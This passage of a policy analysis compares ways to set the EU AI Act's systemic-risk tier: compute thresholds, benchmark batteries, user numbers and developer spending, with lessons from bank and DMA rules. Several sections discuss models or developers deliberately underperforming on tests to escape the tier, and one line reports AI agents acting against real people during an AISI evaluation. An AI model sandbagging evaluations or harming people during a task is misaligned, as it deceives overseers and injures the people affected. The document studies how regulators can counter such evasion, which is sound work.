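| A stronger version on sale | Tests of the product through an ordinary customer account | Cheap, but only possible after release |
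| Undercounted users | Comparison with figures given to investors and advertisers | Those figures may not separate models or countries |
| Deliberate concealment | Whistleblower channel and fines | Someone has to come forward |

Comparing the hardware and model estimates of compute catches careless reporting more easily than fraud. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. Under that rule, a provider could give an accurate hardware estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a model estimate of 9 × 10^24 without being flagged, because the two differ by a factor of only 5.6. A regulator should start asking questions when the estimates differ by a factor of about three. A determined provider can still make the estimates agree, since it supplies the numbers for both.

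Better evidence than developers' own could come from cloud companies, whose billing and performance records can show the most compute that a customer could have used. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, some developers own or are closely tied to their cloud provider, and others could split a training run among several providers. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily obtain these records to prove their compliance.

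A register of chip clusters would help to find undeclared training runs if its threshold were low enough. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth as large would be exempt but could reach the same total in 29 days.

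The regulator can also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check would flag honest developers with efficient methods, such as DeepSeek, so an unusual result should be a reason to request training records, not proof of a false report.

The regulator can afford to rerun the tests on a sample of models. If every benchmark reached the cost limit, rerunning all six on ten models a year would cost $60,000 and take 180 working days, or most of one person's year. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator gets substantially better performance "with the same methods" that the provider claimed to use. That condition is too narrow, because a provider could openly choose weak methods. The regulator should also be able to use the settings that customers get.

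Rerunning dangerous-capability tests costs much more because they need secure facilities. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test. By 1 October 2026, it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

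Hidden questions prevent a model from relying on memorised answers and a developer from suppressing the answers to known questions. They do not reveal a skill that the model hides across a whole subject, because the model would do equally badly on new questions. Comparing public and hidden results is also imprecise. With 198 questions in each set and results near 44%, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so only a gap of ten points or more would be convincing. Basing the decision on the hidden questions is simpler. If the test runs on the provider's servers, the provider can record the questions, so the regulator has to replace them regularly.

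Employees may be the only source of evidence that a low score was intentional. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels. Fines also have to be large and likely enough to outweigh the savings from cheating. If the upper tier would cost a developer €6 million and the maximum fine is €30 million (3% of a €1 billion turnover), cheating would make financial sense whenever the chance of a full fine was below one in five. The blue team's results suggest that model audits alone may not catch cheating that often, so the regulator also needs to rerun tests and get information from insiders.

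### When a battery is harder to game

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of successfully hiding its model's strength on any one test, and the tests fail independently. With three tests, the result depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | What the developer has to do | Chance of escaping the tier |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | Cheat on that test | 50% |
| Any of three tests suffices | Cheat on all three | 12.5% |
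| All three tests required, or three gates | Cheat on at least one | 87.5% |

Three tests can therefore be much better or much worse than one. DeepSeek-V3's results show the problem with gates. It scored 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, so a drop of 11.4 percentage points would put it below the illustrative 65% gate and end the inquiry, even though its overall score would still be about 1.53, far above the cut-off of 0.99.

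A weighted score without gates is harder to manipulate. DeepSeek-V3, for example, would have to score about 26 points lower on GPQA-diamond to fall below the cut-off through that benchmark alone. But a deliberately bad result on one benchmark still offsets good results on the others, and this can pull a model that starts just above the cut-off below it.

The 12.5% figure also assumes that the tests are independent. A model that has learned to imitate a weaker one may do worse on every question-and-answer benchmark, so four such benchmarks could offer little more protection than one. Compute records, benchmark answers and user numbers are more independent because they come from different activities, and the regulator can check them with different outside parties. A developer that under-reports its compute gains nothing under an "any" rule if its benchmark score still puts the model in the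 tier.

If a compute threshold decides which models are tested, a developer can still avoid all the tests by underreporting its training compute, but a lower threshold means it has to hide more. The developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have to hide 74% of the training compute to get below 10^25 FLOP, and 97% to get below 10^24.

If any single test can place a model in the tier, more models will also end up there needlessly. A regulator can avoid much of this by using a high result on any test only to trigger an examination, and basing the decision on a rerun. It should also retest a random sample of the models that score too low on a screening test to be examined further, so that one low score never guarantees that the inquiry will end.

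## Choosing between a simple rule and a battery

Every check that makes a battery harder to game also makes more work for providers and the regulator. A simple rule makes more mistakes, but it is cheap and companies can tell in advance where they stand. Five designs cover most of the choices:

- Compute alone. A model enters the tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and nobody can argue otherwise.
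- Compute with rebuttal and designation, as in the EU now.
- Compute followed by benchmarks. Models above a low gate, here 10^24 FLOP, take capability benchmarks, and the capability score decides.
- A full battery. The regulator also looks at data, safety tests and user numbers, and combines everything into one decision.
- A developer threshold. The stricter duties apply to every company above a certain revenue or spending, whatever its models can do.

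| | Compute alone | Compute, rebuttal, designation | Compute, then benchmarks | Full battery | Developer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Misses efficient models, captures weak large ones | Corrects some of both | Fewest on general capability, if the benchmarks are good | Can catch specific dangers, but depends on the combining rule | Misses strong models from small firms |
| Legal certainty | High, given clear counting rules | High above the threshold, low below it | Providers know early whether tests apply, but not the result | Low | High |
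| Cost to small developers | Almost none | Almost none, unless designated | Up to $6,000 and 18 working days for six benchmarks | Highest | None |
| Speed | Before training | Before training, but designation has no fixed date | When the model is final | After release, if user numbers count | Once a year |
| Main way to game it | Hide or split compute | Hide or split compute | Score low on purpose | Depends on the combining rule | Divide spending among companies |
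| Work for the regulator | Least | Case files and lawsuits | Upkeep of benchmarks, reruns | Most | Checks of accounts |

All five offer more certainty than having no published criteria. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claimed in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models on unspecified grounds.

Benchmarks reduce errors only if they are more accurate than the compute threshold they replace. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models belong in the tier. Suppose compute misclassifies 10% of the models that belong and 10% of those that don't, half of the wrongly captured providers win a rebuttal, and the regulator finds and designates a quarter of the missed models. A low gate might release 2% of the models that belong and half of the rest.

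| Design | Missed models, out of 200 | Needless captures, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 80 |
| Compute with rebuttal and designation | 15 | 40 |
| Gate, then benchmarks with a 10% error rate | 24 | 40 |
| Gate, then benchmarks with a 5% error rate | 14 | 20 |

These rates are invented, but they show what each design depends on. If the benchmarks are no more accurate than compute, the third design misses more models than compute alone, because the gate's errors add to the benchmarks' errors, and it also requires testing 596 models. Benchmarks should be more accurate than compute because they measure the finished model, but only while the regulator keeps replacing saturated ones. The EU's present design depends on how actively the regulator looks for models to designate. If it designates none, the number of missed models stays at 20.

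### Systemic banks: a score from five categories

Bank supervisors have long used a battery with fixed weights. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, designed a score to identify banks whose failure could damage the world financial system. These banks must hold extra capital. The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

- size;
- connections to other financial institutions;
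- how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, such as payments;
- complexity, for example the amount of derivatives it holds;
- activity across borders.

Each category contains one or more indicators. A bank's result on an indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent:

indicator score = bank's amount / total for the sample × 10,000

A bank with 2% of the sample's cross-border lending, for instance, gets 200 points on that indicator. Supervisors combine the indicators within each category, average the five categories and place the bank in a bucket. They can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off.

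| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Suppose a bank has category scores of 300, 200, 200, 250 and 200. The average is 230, which just puts it in the second bucket. If it cuts its complexity score by 4%, from 250 to 240, the average drops to 228 and the bank moves down a bucket. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would then need €2.5 billion less capital.

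For many years, the score relied heavily on figures from the end of the year, so a bank could shrink its indicators in December and let them grow again in January. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in the European Central Bank working paper *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, and cut more when they had more to gain. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

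A regulator of AI models could copy two features of the bank rules. Averaging monthly user numbers would make them harder to manipulate. Using buckets would reduce the gain from cheating, because a bank that moves down one bucket usually lowers its capital requirement by only half a percentage point, whereas an AI provider that stays just below the EU threshold avoids all the upper-tier duties.

The comparison with banks has other limits. A bank can reduce its derivatives and restore them within weeks, but a developer cannot undo computation that has already gone into a model. The closest equivalent in AI is to test a model with little reasoning effort and sell it with more. Banks also take their figures from audited accounts, and a euro of lending means much the same from year to year, whereas a benchmark can stop being useful within months. Finally, the bank score estimates how much damage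 a failure would cause, which depends partly on the bank's size, while high marks in science and mathematics are only indirect evidence of the harm a model could do.

### The Digital Markets Act: numbers first, arguments afterwards

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places competition duties on large digital platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". Its structure is very close to the AI Act's. A gatekeeper has to meet three conditions, and the law presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches set numerical thresholds. MacTech's *Court rules against Apple’s challenge that its App Stores and iOS are* (2026) gives the main figures, and the table adds the rest of the test.

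| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | Market value of €75 billion, or annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion |
| Important gateway between businesses and their customers | 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

The Digital Markets Act's figure of 10,000 business users also appears in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the numerical thresholds can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the European Commission can designate a company that does not meet them after a qualitative investigation. In September 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways despite their user numbers, and in April 2024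 it designated Apple's iPadOS although it was below the user threshold.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested the rebuttal in court. The Commission designated it in September 2023, and ByteDance challenged the decision two months later. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the case in July 2024. ByteDance did not dispute that it met the numbers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, summarises its arguments and why they failed:

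| ByteDance's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Its market value came mainly from China, and its EU turnover was low | A high global value together with many EU users reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users |
| It had no ecosystem that locked users in, many users also used other platforms, and TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram | TikTok had quickly reached half their size, and young users in particular spent more time on it than on other networks |
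| It was a challenger, and Meta and Alphabet had copied its main features | It was a challenger in 2018, but had since strengthened its position despite the copies |

The court found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing these arguments, but that the errors did not make the decision unlawful. LexBlog describes a further dispute over whether the Commission had wrongly rejected non-numerical evidence. A law that allows rebuttal should therefore list the kinds of evidence that count.

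ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used several other platforms, according to CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*. The Commission replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok. Courthouse News reports that ByteDance accused the Commission of applying a law meant for entrenched companies to fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that the law was meant to apply before a platform became untouchable.

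On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Biondi would require a rebuttal to reach a "high degree of plausibility", as Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. That is stricter than ByteDance's position that doubts should suffice, but less strict than the near certainty that the wording of the law seemed to demand. The AI Act also allows rebuttals only "exceptionally", so AI providers and the Commission may well cite the final judgment, although it will concern a different law.

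The case suggests that a numerical presumption can survive in court and that a provider needs strong evidence to defeat it. However, three differences limit what it can show about AI models:

- TikTok could be half the size of Facebook and still be a gatekeeper, because the DMA does not require a platform to match the largest. The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a provider whose model is clearly weaker has a much better argument.
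- User numbers are direct evidence that a platform is a gateway. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, so a provider with good benchmark evidence can offer something more direct than the presumption itself.
- ByteDance's case was still open three years after the designation. TikTok is the same service as in 2023, but few AI models stay near the top for even one year. An AI provider could win in court long after it had stopped selling the model.

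In a separate DMA ruling in July 2026, the General Court rejected Apple's argument that its App Store was not a single service. It decided that the versions for different devices counted as one service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). A similar approach would stop an AI company from dividing its users among several versions of a model. But the court relied on a shared purpose, and nearly all general-purpose models have the same purpose. An AI rule would therefore need a narrower test, such as a shared base model.

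### Compute as a filter and in combination

Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter because capability tests and user numbers both come too late to serve as one. They think compute could then be usefully combined with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers to catch the most widely used. A regulator could also require precautions based on compute, as long as it can remove them when they prove unnecessary.

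*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares an author with that paper, proposes a similar approach. It would use compute to select models for scrutiny, capability results to trigger safety measures, and estimates of actual risk mainly to help set the capability cut-offs.

The strongest reply is that compute was a good filter only under certain conditions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when larger pre-training runs drove progress, regulators could track the scarce chips and energy companies needed and roughly predict what a new model could do. If progress comes from elsewhere, regulators lose much of both advantages. Heim and Koessler partly accept this, since they expect other metrics to matter more if the scaling laws stop holding. Setting a low compute threshold can keep their filter useful for a while, but the regulator then has more models to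 test.

The idea of adding other tests later predates the AI Act's final text. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas proposed an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which about ten models from seven organisations exceeded at the time. He advised against using benchmarks yet, because nobody had a robust method and developers could train models to underperform, but he wanted the law to let the regulator add them. His definition required both high performance and a resource-intensive training run, so a high compute threshold would exclude every efficient model, however well it performed.

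*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), written by a working group at the state governor's request, also favours combinations. The working group considers compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but thinks it is best combined with other metrics for most purposes. It is sceptical of general measures of a developer's size. The report does not specify how to combine the metrics, and the choice affects which companies are covered. California's SB 53 narrowed the set of companies with the heaviest duties by adding a revenue test, whereas accepting benchmark results as an alternative to compute would widen it.

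### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the threshold to companies. In their sample text, a developer falls under the law if it spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, so the regulator would have few companies to watch.

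The case for regulating companies by their spending rests partly on how hard it is to define a model's training compute. If a company uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model with much less compute, legislators would have to decide whether the new model counts. This is harder if human researchers did part of the work, or if the new model goes on to invent another design. A spending rule avoids these questions, and it applies to companies, which change more slowly than models.

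They also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Several small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Company-wide duties can cover such cases, and they also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as new, because the company could report regularly on the capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

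Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one puts a model under stricter rules. This is a good reason to make a battery's safety tests compulsory above a gate, or to leave safety results out of the automatic rule.

They answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers. They reply that the largest companies would still need special rules, but concede that they have no very good answer for the rest.

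That concession is more serious for a capability-based tier than they acknowledge. Renting the chips for a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. A company could pay for 285 such runs before it reached $1 billion, although staff and failed experiments would use up much of that budget. Their best example of an efficient model, OpenAI's o1-mini, came from a large company that a spending threshold would have covered, but the rule depends on efficient models continuing to come from rich companies.

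The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, a law that applies to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, or with at least $100 million of training compute, and covers all of that company's risky activities. This may be the most useful part of their proposal for the EU, because the model test would still cover a small firm with a strong model, while the duties could extend to trade secrets and insider threats.

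### An optional capability test

Some companies want to choose between compute and capability tests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability tests the best metric in principle, but acknowledges that benchmarks saturate too quickly and have too few common standards to give companies legal certainty today. It therefore asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, which it wants the Commission to raise to 10^26 FLOP. Among simple proxies, it prefers compute to data and the amount of investment, which it considers even further removed from capability.

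An option of this kind would help a company with a large but weak model, such as Llama 3.1 405B in the Joint Research Centre's trial. But if providers may choose whichever test keeps their model out, a model enters the tier only when both tests place it there. In the earlier example with two tests, that rule nearly doubled the number of missed models. The current EU rebuttal process already lets a provider submit benchmark results, but the Commission decides whether they are convincing. A fairer option would also require providers below the compute threshold to report strong results.

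The statement also asks for a looser rule on modified models. A draft of the Code of Practice let providers skip some safety work if a modified model scored no higher than the original on all leading general benchmarks. The statement would require this only for most of the relevant categories, and suggests six, including software engineering and autonomy. A model could then improve greatly in those two and still qualify for the exemption because it had not improved in the other four. This is hard to defend because those two abilities are among the most useful in a cyberattack.

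### Whether compute favours certain technologies

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) object in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that a compute threshold treats developers differently according to their methods. Under the principle of technological neutrality, a law should regulate a product's effects and leave companies free to choose how to build it. Two models with equal abilities can fall into different tiers because one developer used a large training run and the other distilled a larger model. The distilled model may inherit much of the larger one's risk. The think tank CERRE published the paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters but bear no responsibility for its conclusions.

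Meyers and colleagues add that a proxy leads companies and officials to argue over how to count FLOP when they should be finding out what the model can do. The researchers expect the threshold to become less important as the AI Office gains experience. EU merger law needs simple turnover thresholds because it covers companies from the whole economy. But relatively few providers have models that might pose systemic risk, so the office could examine them in more detail.

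They mention the number of users as a simple alternative that is neutral between technologies. They also consider it easier to measure and much harder to game, but both claims are doubtful because companies can easily undercount their users. A user threshold would also miss a highly capable model with a few hundred customers, even though that many could be enough for a serious cyberattack.

*Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* offers the strongest reply to the principle of technology neutrality. It finds that the AI Act's departures from neutrality, including its special rules for general-purpose models, significantly improved the law's scope and its ability to cope with change. This supports having such rules, but does not show that 10^25 FLOP is the right way to apply them. Benchmarks would answer much of the CERRE objection because they compare results rather than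 methods. A low compute gate would still depart from neutrality, but only in deciding which models are tested.

### One efficient model under all five designs

Suppose a firm with 30 employees and $10 million in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scores 1.4 on capability, above the GPT-4o cut-off of 0.99 and outside the margin for borderline scores. It has 3,000 users.

| Design | Result | When the firm finds out | What the classification costs the firm |
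|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Out | Before training | A compute estimate |
| Compute, rebuttal, designation | Out, unless the Commission designates it | No fixed date | A compute estimate, plus legal costs if the Commission opens a case |
| Compute, then benchmarks | In | When the model is final, with a forecast earlier | Up to $6,000 and 18 working days |
| Full battery | In or out, depending on the combining rule | Possibly only after release | The benchmarks, safety tests and user reports |
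| Developer threshold | Out | From its yearly accounts | Nothing |

Under a rule based on compute alone, the regulator never looks at the model because the firm is at half the threshold. The EU's present rule has the same result at first because of the notification gap. The Commission would have to notice the benchmark results itself, perhaps in the firm's own advertising, and it may not notice a small firm with 3,000 users for months.

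The gate at 10^24 FLOP works best here. The firm knows before training that its model will have to take the tests, and the score then places the model in the tier before release. The firm could still try to get a low score, but it would have to hide 80% of its compute to avoid the tests.

The full battery could do worse despite using more information. Suppose the regulator requires a model to pass a majority of three tests: compute, capability and reach. The model passes only the capability test, so it stays out of the tier. It would also stay out if the regulator required all three, but it would enter if any one were enough. More tests help only if the rule for combining them stops low compute and few users from outweighing high capability.

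The firm falls far below a developer threshold, whether the law sets it at $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If a large AI company bought the firm, the stricter duties would apply at once, although the model had not changed.

Complying with the upper-tier duties could easily cost the firm more than the $3.5 million or so it paid for chips. A regulator could keep the model in the tier but adjust the duties, much as the Basel buckets adjust capital requirements. The firm would have to protect the model's parameters from theft and test for dangerous abilities straight away, because a single capable attacker could be enough to cause harm. It could wait to study political bias across the EU until the model had many more than 3,000 users.
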